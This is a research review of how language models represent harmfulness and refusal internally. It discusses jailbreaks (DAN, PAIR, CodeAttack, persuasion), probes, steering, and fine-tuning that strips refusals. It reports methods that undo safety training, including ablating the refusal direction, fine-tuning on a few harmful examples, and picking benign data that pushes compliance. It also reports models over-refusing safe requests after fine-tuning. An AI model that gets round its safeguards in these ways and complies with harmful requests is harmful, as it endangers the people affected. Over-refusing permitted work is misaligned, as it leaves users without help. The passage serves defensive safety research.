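Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *HARC*. They computed a second pair of directions from hidden states averaged over the first 32 tokens of the model's reply. For harmfulness, they subtracted the average for harmless answers from the average for harmful ones. For refusal, they compared refusals with harmful answers, which they obtained by removing the refusal direction. Both sides of the refusal comparison are replies to harmful requests, so the difference should mostly reflect how the model responds to such requests.

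At layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness directions from the prompt and the reply pointed in roughly the same direction, and so did the two refusal directions. Harmfulness and refusal were nearly at right angles to each other. Differences between token positions can't easily produce this pattern, because each concept's direction changes little from prompt to reply.

The separation depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine similarity between the prompt-side harmfulness and refusal directions peaks around layer 12, where all four directions overlap heavily. It then falls, and the separation is widest between layers 20 and 28. Chua and colleagues found the same overall structure in five model families. A harmfulness probe in the middle layers may therefore respond partly to refusal, even when applied at the end of the instruction. A probe in the late layers is more likely to distinguish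 the two.

### Repeating the reply-inversion test

Reblitz-Richardson also repeated the reply-inversion experiment on newer models. Adding the harmfulness direction flipped 33% of the replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding any large enough vector can change some of a model's answers, so a follow-up on Llama compared the harmfulness direction with random directions of the same length. In the follow-up, the harmfulness direction flipped no replies and moved them slightly towards "safe". Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim on Qwen alone.

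A steering vector that is too short does nothing, and one that is too long disrupts the model whatever its direction. An earlier attempt with the unscaled difference of means found no effect, which Reblitz-Richardson attributes to the vector's size. Zhao and colleagues tested Llama 2 and Llama 3, so the failure in Llama-3.1 doesn't contradict their result, but it shows that the effect can disappear in a closely related model when the steering changes.

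Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) partly answer the worry about disruption in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*. They asked whether the harm signal is the same for every kind of harm, and adapted the reply-inversion task to Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each of 11 categories, such as malware or fraud, they wrote 100 pairs of prompts, with the two prompts in each pair matched in topic and wording. In one pair, the first prompt requests a plan to grow cannabis in a hidden indoor operation, and the second requests the same for heirloom tomatoes. They used a twelfth set, which mixed all the categories, to get a general harmfulness direction $v_g$.

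From each category's direction $v_c$, they then removed everything that it shared with the general one:

$$\tilde v_c=v_c-(v_c\cdot\hat v_g)\,\hat v_g,$$

where $\hat v_g$ is $v_g$ scaled to length 1. If the category direction is (3, 2) and the general direction points along the first number, the remainder is (0, 2). The remainder is always at right angles to general harmfulness at that layer, so one might expect it to carry only the topic.

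For some categories, the remainder also changed the models' answers. The team added each remainder to the tokens that describe a harmless request and counted how often the answer changed to "Certainly". The remainders for hate, harassment and violence and for adult content had the largest effects in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violations had smaller effects, and the rest had little or none. The order of the categories was very similar across models, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.97 (1 would mean an identical order). The added vectors all had the same length at each layer of a given model, and several hardly changed the answers, so the large effects can't be explained just by the disruption from adding a vector of that size.

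In the same experiment, steering could make a model judge requests harmful while rarely making it refuse. In Qwen2.5-7B, the remainder for hate, harassment and violence raised the share of "Certainly" answers by 60.6 percentage points, but when Park and colleagues added it to ordinary harmless instructions, the model refused only 1.0% of them. The remainder for illegal activity raised "Certainly" answers by only 5.1 points but caused refusals in 7.1% of cases. Weaker steering in the refusal test can't explain this, because the team used the same strength there and also steered the markers after the instruction. Across all the categories, though, remainders that made requests seem more harmful tended to cause more refusals, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.94 within each model.

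Park and colleagues also found that directions at right angles at one layer can still be linked through later layers. When they added a remainder at one layer, the hidden states at later layers usually moved towards the general harmfulness direction, because the layers in between had converted the remainder into that direction. The shift was larger than when they added random vectors that were also at right angles to the harmfulness direction. The harmfulness and refusal directions could be linked in the same way, so even a cosine of exactly 0 at some layer would not mean that they operate independently.

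### What harmful fine-tuning leaves in place

To compare requests, Zhao and colleagues turned closeness to the clusters into a score, which they call the model's belief. (Like "recognises", the word need not imply awareness.) If $x$ is the hidden state and $\mu$ the centre of a cluster, the cosine version of the score is

$$\Delta=\cos(x,\mu_{\text{refused harmful}})-\cos(x,\mu_{\text{answered harmless}}),$$

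averaged over the middle layers. A hidden state with a cosine of 0.8 to the first centre and 0.6 to the second scores 0.2, which puts it on the harmful side. Computed at the end of the instruction, the score measures belief in harmfulness. At the end of the prompt, it measures belief in refusal.

Zhao and colleagues first applied these scores to jailbreaks, prompts that users write to get round a model's safeguards. They report that jailbreak prompts had negative refusal scores overall, but some still had high harmfulness scores. Since a jailbreak doesn't change the model's weights, this shows that even an unmodified model can register harm and still comply.

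Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. They found that this reversed the models' refusals but had only "minimal impact" on their belief in harmfulness. The models now answered harmful requests, even though their hidden states at the end of the instruction still resembled those for harmful requests. In the three-number formula, $h$ had hardly changed, which is evidence against the idea that the models had stopped recognizing harmful requests.

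Lee and colleagues' results agree with this on the main point, since their fixed probes also went on ranking most harmful requests above harmless ones after harmful fine-tuning. However, the probes' scores often shifted so far that the old threshold stopped working. $\Delta$ is less sensitive to some shifts, because a change that moves a hidden state closer to both centres, or further from both, largely cancels out, whereas a probe with a fixed threshold has no second centre to compare with. Recomputing the centres on the fine-tuned model would also remove most of a shift shared by all the hidden states.

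The harmfulness score can't show whether fine-tuning cut the link between harmfulness and refusal or left it intact and overrode the refusal later, but the refusal score might. If fine-tuning had cut the link, harmful requests should no longer produce a refusal signal at the end of the prompt. The paper's abstract mentions only harmfulness, but Zhao and colleagues say on the project page that fine-tuning also had minimal impact on the belief in refusal. If so, the fine-tuned models still formed much of the old refusal signal but complied anyway, which points to an override somewhere after the middle layers. Leong and colleagues found a late push towards compliant openings in Llama 2 that would fit this. The score at the end of the prompt would also have stopped tracking the model's behaviour, which was the reason for calling it a belief in refusal.

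Zhao and colleagues suggest a possible reason why fine-tuning a model on a few harmful examples weakens its refusals so widely. They found that the harmfulness direction varies across categories of risk, while the refusal direction is more consistent. If fine-tuning mainly acts on what the categories share, training a model to accept one kind of harmful request would also weaken its refusals of other kinds. This explanation fits Qi and colleagues' finding that ten examples were enough to undo refusals on hundreds of unrelated requests, but a direct test would have to track both directions while fine-tuning a model on a single category.

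### Latent Guard

A harm signal that survives fine-tuning could serve as a safeguard even when the model no longer refuses. Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard on this idea. It classifies a request by whether the hidden state at the end of the instruction lies closer to the harmful or the harmless cluster. If the detector flags a request, the developer can cut off the reply. Latent Guard needs no second language model, because the chat model already computes these hidden states.

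Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta trained to classify unsafe content. They used requests that the chat models had handled wrongly: successful jailbreaks of several kinds, plain harmful requests the models had answered, and harmless ones they had refused. Latent Guard did about as well as Llama Guard overall and better in some categories. Its largest reported advantage was on jailbreaks that use persuasion, where it classified 75% correctly on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard.

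Every prompt in the persuasion test is harmful, so accuracy there is the share that the detector catches, and a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. The harmless requests would expose such a detector, and Latent Guard did particularly well on them. It still missed a quarter of the persuasion prompts, classifying them as harmless at the position where harm should be easiest to read. Persuasion therefore sometimes weakens the harm signal as well as the refusal that normally follows from it.

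Latent Guard also kept working after harmful fine-tuning, which gives the finding about belief a practical use. Leong and colleagues had proposed a similar detector for Llama 2, with probes in the middle layers at the end of the prompt. Latent Guard reads an earlier token, so its result should depend less on whether the model is about to refuse.

### Recognition while the model writes its reply

Jailbreaks that hide the harm in a request raise the question of whether the model registers it later, once the harmful text starts to appear. Chua and colleagues tested this with three kinds of attack on Llama-3.1-8B. DAN asks the model to play a character without restrictions, PAIR rewrites the request until it succeeds, and CodeAttack disguises it as a programming task. They measured successful attacks along the harmfulness and refusal directions at layer 27:

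| Attack | Harmfulness signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| PAIR | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

DAN fits the pattern Zhao and colleagues described, in which the model registers harm but doesn't refuse. PAIR is more puzzling, because its attacks succeeded even though the prompts strongly activated the refusal direction.

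During the reply, the hidden states for the DAN and PAIR jailbreaks resembled those for ordinary harmful answers. The harmfulness and refusal signals were both strong by then, but the model kept writing. Chua and colleagues conclude that the refusal signal comes too late to change a reply already under way.

This evidence for recognition is weaker than the evidence from the prompt. A direction that separates harmful replies from harmless ones may partly detect the topic or vocabulary of the text. Chua and colleagues also measured each attack at the token where its signal peaked, which makes the signals look stronger than they are across the whole reply. The models had their original weights, so the result doesn't show that a model behaves the same way after harmful fine-tuning.

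HARC is a training method that tries to close the gap between recognition and refusal by making harmful requests activate both directions together, in the prompt and in the reply. Averaged over four kinds of jailbreak, the success rate fell from 43.0% to 9.2% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% in Qwen2.5-7B. The models didn't become more likely overall to refuse harmless requests. But Chua and colleagues could break the protection by fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples. They attribute this to HARC adjusting only a narrow part of the hidden state, which leaves the model's other abilities intact but also makes HARC easy to undo with further training.

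## Newer models trained on harmful and on harmless data

Leong and colleagues' fixed probes worked badly in the upper layers of Llama 2 after harmful fine-tuning. This left open whether those layers had lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests or only represented it differently. Tian and colleagues used retrained probes on newer models.

### Probes retrained after harmful fine-tuning

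Tian and colleagues wanted a way to protect models that write code. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B for two passes over 300 general harmful requests with compliant answers. They applied probes to the last prompt token of 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests from CySecBench, a collection of cybersecurity prompts.

The AUC curves for the original and fine-tuned models nearly coincided, staying above 0.97 in the late layers. Meanwhile, the models' answers to 198 harmful coding requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, changed almost completely:

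| Model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 8.08% | 98.48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.25% | 96.97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.81% | 97.47% |

A judge model graded each reply from 1 to 5, and a grade of 3 or more counted as a harmful answer. This threshold is fairly low, since a reply can receive a 3 for engaging with the request without clearly severe harm.

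Tian and colleagues point out that success with retrained probes doesn't prove that the original safety mechanism is intact. But the fine-tuned models are in one respect a cleaner test than the originals, where a probe could simply detect a coming refusal. Harmful fine-tuning cut the average probability of opening with a refusal from 0.86 to 0.05 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and left it between 0.03 and 0.07 in all five models the team measured. With so few refusals coming, the retrained probe must mostly be using something else, such as the harm in the request, its topic, or the kind of answer the model is about to give.

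The team also tracked several thousand MLP neurons whose activity in the original models strongly indicated a harmful request. After fine-tuning, between 43.7% and 55.2% of these neurons were less active on harmful requests, depending on the model. Tian and colleagues call this extensive suppression, but about half the neurons would also have become less active if fine-tuning had pushed each one up or down at random. The percentages therefore don't show that the harm signal as a whole grew weaker. The average size of the changes would be more informative.

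For one example from Llama-3.1-8B, the team used the logit lens to find the top-ranked words at the start of the reply in each layer from 16 to 32. In the original model, "cannot" was the top word at one position by layer 18. In the fine-tuned model, "Sure" and "Here" began to appear around layer 20, and no refusal word ranked first in any of these layers. This suggests that the refusal never formed, rather than forming and being overridden in the last layer. But this is a single example, and a refusal word could have been a close second.

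### Refusals that turn into harmful answers

Training on general harmful examples weakened refusal of harmful coding requests more than training on either of two sets of harmful coding examples. One of the coding sets produced a different kind of failure. Tian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on that set's 300 examples, then calculated how likely the model was to begin its reply to each of 110 HarmBench requests with a refusal.

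| Probability of a refusal opening | Requests | Replies that began as refusals and turned harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.6 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.6–0.9 | 68 | 52 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 32 | 22 |

The three groups contain all 110 requests, so this model still had a substantial tendency to open with a refusal for each one. Even so, 83 of the 110 replies (about 75%) gave harmful content after an opening refusal. A search for refusal phrases would have counted these replies as refusals.

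When the team trained the same model on the general examples, it rarely opened with a refusal, although they measured this on different requests. So the same number of harmful examples can remove the opening of a refusal in one case and mainly its continuation in another. The probe experiment covers only the general examples, and nobody has shown that the model trained on coding examples has the same internal separation. Its frequent refusal openings do suggest that it still responded to something in the harmful requests.

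After training on the general examples, models also refused more of the requests in XSTest, a set of safe requests that sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill a computer process. The refusal rate rose from 6.83% to 62.65% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 7.63% to 75.90% for Llama-3.2-3B, and from 4.34% to 58.95% on average over five models. This fits poorly with the idea that harmful fine-tuning makes a model generally more compliant. In the three-number formula, a stronger push to comply (a higher $b$) could only lower these rates.

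Tian and colleagues report the XSTest figures as a baseline for their defence, not to explain the loss of refusals. In contrast, Lee and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B and two other models refused none of the safe XSTest requests after harmful fine-tuning, compared with 3.5% before. The rise in false refusals is therefore not a general effect of harmful fine-tuning. It could come from the training examples, the training settings or the way the judge classified replies. Whatever the cause, the models in the probe experiment had not become willing to answer every request.

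### Why fixed and retrained probes disagree

If harmful fine-tuning changes the direction in which a model encodes harmfulness, a fixed probe could fail in Llama 2 while retrained probes succeed in newer models. Tian and colleagues measured this change by computing a harmfulness direction from 48 harmful and 48 harmless requests, before and after fine-tuning. The angle between the two directions averaged 54.4° over five models and reached 69° in Llama-3.1-8B and 72° in Llama-3.2-3B.

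A short calculation shows what such a rotation does to a fixed probe. Suppose that the averages for harmful and harmless requests lie $d$ standard deviations apart, and that the scores in both groups follow a normal distribution with the same spread. The AUC is then

$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. With $d=5$, the AUC is 0.9998. If the difference between the averages keeps its length but rotates by 69°, the gap along the old direction shrinks to $5\cos 69^\circ\approx1.8$. A fixed probe that reads the old direction now has an AUC of about 0.90, while a retrained probe can follow the rotation and still reach 0.9998. The calculation assumes that the spread is the same in every direction, which is unlikely in a real model.

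Even so, it shows why a large rotation doesn't contradict the high AUCs that Lee and colleagues found with fixed probes. Those AUCs were somewhat inflated, because the team scored the fine-tuned models on the same requests it had used to train the probes. When the team tested Llama-3.1-8B on new requests, the AUC was between 0.824 and 0.942. The old direction still largely separated harmful from harmless requests, but less well than the original figures suggested.

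As in Llama 2, the fixed probe worked worse in higher layers of some of Lee and colleagues' models. They kept the old probe direction but moved its threshold, aiming to wrongly flag about 5% of harmless requests. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy was 0.96–0.97 at layer 9 but only 0.63–0.70 at layer 24. The test had twice as many harmful requests as harmless ones, so labelling everything harmful would have scored 0.67. Before fine-tuning, a probe at layer 24 had done slightly better than one at layer 9. The decline across layers was milder in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.81–0.89 to 0.72–0.74. They didn't test the top quarter of the layers, where the old direction may work even less well.

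A change of encoding is therefore a good explanation for the drop in Llama 2, but the evidence for it is indirect. Leong and colleagues used an older model, ten training examples and requests on many subjects, while the retrained probes come from newer models trained on 300 examples and from requests about cybersecurity alone. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap between the results.

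Settling the question for Llama 2 would require training new probes on layers 20 to 32 of the explicitly trained model and comparing them with the old ones on the same held-out requests, at the same token. If the new probes did about as well as probes on the original model, the information would still be present at that token but represented differently. If they did as badly as the old ones, fine-tuning would have removed the information from that token, or at least made it undetectable by a linear classifier. The next step would be to probe the end of the user's instruction, where Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states depend less on whether the model is about to refuse.

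Tian and colleagues developed a defence that trains the model to keep refusing eight fixed harmful requests while it is also being trained on the harmful examples. Across five models and three tests, this lowered the average rate of harmful answers from 95.08% to 23.05%. It also reduced the direction's rotation from 54.4° to 20.4°, even though the extra training directly targeted only the words of the reply. Part of the rotation may therefore reflect a change in what the model is about to write. If so, the measured direction represents some refusal as well as harmfulness.

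### What harmless training data changes

In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied benign fine-tuning by training three models on 10,000 randomly chosen examples from either Alpaca or Dolly, another public collection of instructions and answers. The table gives the share of answers to DirectHarm4, a set of plainly harmful requests, that the classifier Llama Guard 3 labeled harmful.

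| Model | Original | After Alpaca | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.75% | 23.75% | 79.00% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.00% | 61.75% | 80.50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.50% | 61.75% | 78.50% |

To see what had changed inside Llama-3-8B, they computed two directions from the original model. The first is a harmfulness direction, taken from 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests at the last token of the prompt. The second is a compliance direction, the difference between the average hidden states during harmful answers and during refusals of the same requests. They then measured how far the hidden state at the last prompt token of each DirectHarm4 request lay along each direction, before and after benign fine-tuning.

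Both scores rose, starting from the middle layers. Zhang and colleagues say the harmfulness score rose very slightly, staying around zero, while the compliance score rose considerably more. They plot both shifts across the layers but give no figures for their size.

Zhang and colleagues calculated the harmfulness score by subtracting the harmful average from the harmless one, the reverse of Zhao and colleagues' order, so a higher score means that a request looks more harmless. The rise in the score therefore means that fine-tuning moved the harmful requests a little towards the harmless side. In a two-dimensional plot of the hidden states, harmful and harmless requests remained clearly separate after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model can still distinguish the two kinds of request and that greater compliance explains the harmful answers.

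The first conclusion is reasonable, though it rests on a plot rather than an AUC or similar measure. The second is harder to support from these measurements. Once the model has started to answer harmful requests, its hidden state at the last token of the prompt will almost inevitably look more like that of a model that complies. The compliance score measures this change in the hidden state but doesn't identify what caused the change in behaviour.

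Measuring the compliance score on harmless requests as well would help distinguish a general push to comply from a lost link. In the toy model, the tendency to comply is $b-w\cdot h$, with $h=3$ for harmful requests and $h=-1$ for harmless ones. Raising $b$ from 1 to 5 raises the tendency by 4 for both. Cutting the link, so that $w$ falls from 1 to 0, raises it by 3 for harmful requests but lowers it by 1 for harmless ones. A general push to comply should therefore raise the score on harmless requests too, whereas a lost link should not. Zhang and colleagues compared scores from before and after fine-tuning, but only for harmful requests, so their comparison can't separate the two.

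They have better evidence that the compliance direction matters, because they used it to choose training data. For each example in Alpaca or Dolly, they computed

$$\text{compliance shift}=\left(\bar h(y')-\bar h(y)\right)\cdot v,$$

where $v$ is the compliance direction, $\bar h(y')$ the average hidden state over the answer in the training set, and $\bar h(y)$ the average over the answer that the original model would give. (In practice they approximated $\bar h(y)$ by the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which saved them from generating an answer for every example.) A high score means that the example would pull the model towards compliance. They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the 1,000 highest-scoring Dolly examples and, separately, on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones. The first model gave harmful answers to 91.00% of DirectHarm4 requests and the second to 2.00%, fewer than the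 original model's 12.75%. A random 1,000 examples gave 37.00%.

The high-scoring examples also have longer answers and include more brainstorming and open questions, while the low-scoring ones are mostly classification or questions about a supplied passage. A model trained on brief factual answers might give fewer harmful answers only because it writes less. Showing that the compliance direction itself predicts the damage would require comparing examples of similar length and type.

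### Harmless requests that a model used to refuse

Some examples in an ordinary dataset are not entirely innocent. One of the high-scoring Dolly examples that Zhang and colleagues print explains how to fake a fever to get out of school. A safety-trained model might tend to refuse such a request, so training on the answer could teach it to comply despite that tendency. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Safety Offset Learning*, using harmless requests that a model often refuses.

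The researchers rewrote 1,000 harmless instructions to make the original model more likely to refuse them, and kept the ordinary, harmless answers. Llama-3.1-8B refused 34.2% of the rewritten instructions before training and 1.9% afterwards. A separate safety classifier flagged none of the training examples as harmful. They then tested three models on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and had a judge model grade each reply from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). The table shows the average grades after training on different kinds of data.

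| Model | Ordinary harmless examples | Harmless examples rewritten to prompt refusals | Harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.04 | 2.56 | 4.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.13 | 2.82 | 4.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.00 | 2.08 | 4.59 |

The rewritten examples did much more damage than ordinary ones, but much less than harmful ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, 94% of replies to AdvBench no longer contained a refusal phrase, yet the average grade was only 2.82. Many replies therefore contained no refusal but gave little harmful help.

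A second experiment tested whether the strength of the original refusals mattered independently of other properties of the data. Wang and colleagues took 100 harmless examples and made four versions of each instruction, keeping the answer the same. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the instructions in the four versions. After training on each version separately, its average harmfulness grade on AdvBench was 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03. The more often the model had refused the harmless requests, the more harmful its answers became, although the team trained only one model per version.

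Frequent refusals before training did not always lead to a large loss of refusals afterwards, however. Another test on Llama-3.1-8B added alarming words to harmless requests and varied their number and position. With several words at the end of each request, the model refused 94% of the requests before training, but only 5% of its replies to AdvBench lacked a refusal phrase afterwards. With the same words scattered through each request, it refused 91% before training, and 69% of its AdvBench replies lacked a refusal phrase afterwards. With a single scattered word, the figures were 33% and 11%.

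Wang and colleagues attribute the contrast to a shortcut. When the alarming words always appear in the same place, the model can learn to ignore words there and otherwise refuse as before. When the position varies, that rule doesn't work, and the model learns something broader. On their account, the change spreads to harmful requests only if the model originally refused many of the training requests and no superficial feature lets it treat them as an exception. Each combination of number and position had only one training run, so the large contrasts are more reliable than the small ones.

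It is still unclear what the model learns more broadly. It may learn to answer despite recognizing danger, which would be a lost link or an override. Or it may learn that features it once treated as signs of danger are harmless, which would weaken recognition itself. Wang and colleagues measured replies and weight changes but trained no harmfulness probe, so their experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities.

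Zhao and colleagues' work gives a reason to favour the first. They found that when a model mistakenly refused harmless requests, its representations of them at the end of the instruction were closer to the harmless cluster than to the harmful one. If the same holds for the rewritten requests, the model never represented them as harmful, and it could learn to answer them without any change in recognition. But the rewriting was meant to make refusal more likely, and it may have produced requests that the model does represent as harmful. Probing the rewritten requests before training, and AdvBench afterwards, would answer the question.

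The team also compared the weight changes from this training with those from harmful fine-tuning. Across all the weights examined, the rewritten examples changed the model in a similar direction to the original harmless versions, with a cosine of 0.62. Their cosines with the changes from two harmful datasets were only 0.14 and 0.30. In the 5% of weights where the rewritten and original examples differed most, the rewritten examples had cosines of 0.13 and 0.23 with the two harmful datasets, compared with 0.04 and 0.20 for the originals. Since the rewritten examples' cosines were no higher here than across all the weights, they are weak evidence that the rewritten examples teach a model the same thing as harmful fine-tuning.

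As a further control, Wang and colleagues trained a model on the rewritten requests paired with refusals. If the damage comes from replacing refusals with answers, this training should cause none. The model refused every AdvBench request, but it also refused all 200 harmless test requests, always in the same words. When the training refusals were more varied, the model still refused 66.5% of the harmless requests. Because the model refused so indiscriminately, the control could not show whether its safety training survived, and the team calls the question unresolved.

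### Models whose internal separation weakens

The clearest apparent counter-case comes from guard models, which developers train to classify requests or replies as safe or unsafe before another model acts on them. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, fine-tuned three of them on 2,000 examples from Alpaca. They tested behaviour on 20 harmful prompts, searching for words that indicate a refusal or compliance and counting everything else as ambiguous. To measure the internal separation, they used a Fisher score,

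$$F=\frac{\lVert\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}\rVert}{\sigma_{\text{harmful}}+\sigma_{\text{harmless}}},$$

the distance between the two groups' average hidden states divided by the sum of their spreads. All the figures below come from the last layer.

| Guard model | Refusals, before → after | Ambiguous replies | Distance between averages | Fisher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 85% → 0% | 15% → 100% | 12.19 → 0.00 | 0.68 → 0.00 |
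| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% → 15% | 90% → 75% | 12.34 → 9.97 | 0.62 → 0.47 |
| WildGuard | 35% → 5% | 65% → 90% | 11.03 → 7.94 | 0.97 → 1.01 |

In Granite Guardian, the separation collapsed along with the refusals, but the model didn't begin to comply with harmful requests. All 20 replies were ambiguous, and Hossain and colleagues describe the output as off-topic and incoherent. They also compared the pattern of similarities between prompts in the original and the fine-tuned model, and found no resemblance. This is what one would expect if the fine-tuned model produced almost the same hidden state for every prompt. Such a model couldn't tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and it probably couldn't make unrelated distinctions either, such as between English and French.

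Granite Guardian is therefore a poor comparison for chat models that remain fluent but answer harmful requests after fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues attribute its collapse to specialisation, arguing that a guard model's safety information is concentrated in a few directions that ordinary training easily overwrites. Testing the model on distinctions unrelated to safety, such as language or topic, would show whether fine-tuning had damaged safety information in particular. A technical fault in the training run is also possible, since nothing similar happened to the other two models.

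For Llama Guard, the separation weakened while refusals increased. The changes in behaviour mean little, because a guard model normally outputs a verdict and the search for refusal words failed to classify 90% of the original model's replies. The fall in the Fisher score from 0.62 to 0.47 is better evidence of a partial loss, though it comes from a small set of prompts, some repeated, and from the last layer alone.

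WildGuard's results are closer to the pattern in chat models. Its refusals fell from 35% to 5%, but its Fisher score barely changed. The distance between the two groups' average hidden states shrank by 28%, so the spread within the groups must have shrunk by a similar proportion, leaving the groups about as distinct relative to their spread as before. Over four larger sets of harmful prompts, WildGuard's rate of harmful output rose from 9.2% to 17.1%.

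## OLMo-3: recognition comes from pretraining, refusal from later training

The experiments so far compare chat models before and after fine-tuning. Another approach is to examine earlier stages of training to find when recognition and refusal first formed. If a model could already tell harmful requests from harmless ones before its developers trained it to refuse, undoing that training might leave the ability intact.

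OLMo-3 suits this question because its developer, the research institute Ai2, released copies of the model from many points in its training. Pretraining produces the base model, which Ai2 then trains in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation (which uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies) and reinforcement learning.

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested these copies on SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a safe model should decline. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them. The figure was 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, the first of the three stages, and 3.9% for the final chat model, so nearly all the change in behaviour came with that first stage. The base model didn't necessarily decline the other 61%, since it may have failed to give a useful answer.

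### Moral content during pretraining

Reblitz-Richardson tracked moral content across 25 saved versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3. Moral content here means whatever distinguishes morally loaded text from neutral text. In one illustrative pair, the morally loaded text describes a driver who stops to help a fallen cyclist, and the neutral text describes a driver who slows down near a cyclist and waits for the light to change.

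The study computed a difference-of-means direction for each of three collections of text: short stories, fables and everyday moral judgments. Using three sources reduces the risk that a direction reflects a quirk of one collection. The three directions define what the study calls the moral subspace, which contains every direction that can be made by adding multiples of them. This subspace has three dimensions, while the model's full space has 4,096.

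At step 1,000 of pretraining, whose main stage lasts about 1.4 million steps, the subspace already had a cosine similarity of 0.869 to its form at the end of pretraining. The similarity later rose to 0.999, but the early value is more informative, because the subspace is bound to resemble its final form as training ends.

Supervised fine-tuning then lowered the similarity to 0.757, a rotation of about 40 degrees. The similarity stayed between 0.757 and 0.759 through the later stages. A probe for moral content scored 100% at every saved version, but such a score is little help in tracking development. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that a similar probe on a smaller OLMo model levelled off at about 95% within 4,000 steps. The rotation resembles the one Tian and colleagues measured after harmful fine-tuning, where retrained probes also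 kept working.

### A refusal direction with a weak precursor

Reblitz-Richardson compared the chat model's refusal direction with a direction computed in the base model from harmful and harmless requests. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.155, an angle of about 81 degrees.

The similarity between the base model's direction and the later refusal direction is low but above chance. Two unrelated directions in this space would typically have a similarity of about 0.012, and 95% of random directions with a realistic pattern of variation stayed below 0.070. The base model therefore has a weak precursor of the refusal direction. Noise can't explain the low value, because directions computed from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly. The precursor also didn't grow into the later refusal direction. Over 13 versions from late in pretraining, it converged to its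 final form while its similarity to the later direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

The study contrasts this 0.155 with the moral subspace's 0.999, but the 0.999 compares two points in pretraining, while the 0.155 compares the base model with the chat model. The moral subspace's figure for that same comparison is 0.757, which is still far above 0.155. Part of this gap may come from the chat format, because the study measured the refusal direction at a marker just before the reply, and such markers play a much larger role in chat models than in base models.

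Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found a similar contrast in Llama-3.1-8B, between refusal and a direction that separates true statements from false ones. Truth probes trained on the base model worked about as well on the chat model as the chat model's own probes, with accuracy differing by at most 3.8 percentage points on six datasets. The base model's refusal direction transferred badly:

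| Direction used on the chat model | Refusal of harmful requests when removed | Refusal of harmless requests when added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| The base model's | 95% | 8% |
| The chat model's own | 1% | 100% |

The base model's direction therefore has very little effect in the chat model. But it also has little effect in the base model, where removing it only reduced refusals of harmful requests from 21% to 17%. So some refusal exists before safety training, and a difference of means may not capture it well.

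### Harmfulness in base models

Moral content differs from harmfulness. A request for a story about betraying a friend is harmless even though the story is morally loaded, and a request for bomb-making instructions may contain no moral language. In OLMo-3, the harmfulness direction overlaps only moderately with the moral subspace. The checkpoint results alone therefore can't establish that recognition of harmful requests comes from pretraining.

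Weng and colleagues probed for harmfulness itself in their 18 pairs of base and chat models. The probes could already separate harmful from harmless prompts in the base models, and their average AUC did not systematically improve after the later training. The MLPs' selective push towards refusal words on harmful prompts did grow in all 18 pairs, while attention's grew in only 12.

To check whether the MLPs had started to push harder on words of every kind, the team compared refusal words with 16 matched sets of other words. The MLPs' push towards refusal words was 1.10 times the typical push towards the other sets in the base models, which is almost no preference, and 4.20 times in the chat models.

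The team took readings from the two kinds of model at somewhat different positions because only the chat models used a chat format. When they repeated the test on six pairs with identical inputs and positions, the stronger push remained. These results fill the main gap in the OLMo-3 evidence, but they come from retrained probes, which can succeed by detecting a prompt's topic.

### Why a late addition can be easy to remove

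Removing the refusal direction $\hat r$ from a hidden state $h$ uses the same subtraction that Park and colleagues applied to their category directions, and gives a new hidden state $h'$. Some other part of the model may use the hidden state by measuring how far it lies along a moral direction $\hat m$. If both directions have length 1, that measurement becomes

$$\hat m\cdot h'=\hat m\cdot h-(\hat r\cdot h)(\hat r\cdot\hat m).$$

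Suppose the hidden state lies 5 units along the moral direction and 10 along the refusal direction. If the two directions have a cosine of 0.1, removing the refusal component lowers the moral measurement from 5 to 4, which would probably change few answers. If the cosine is 0.6, the measurement falls to −1 and changes sign.

The damage therefore depends on how much the directions overlap, and only indirectly on when they formed. Timing matters because an ability that formed before refusal must have worked without it at first, though later training could still link the two.

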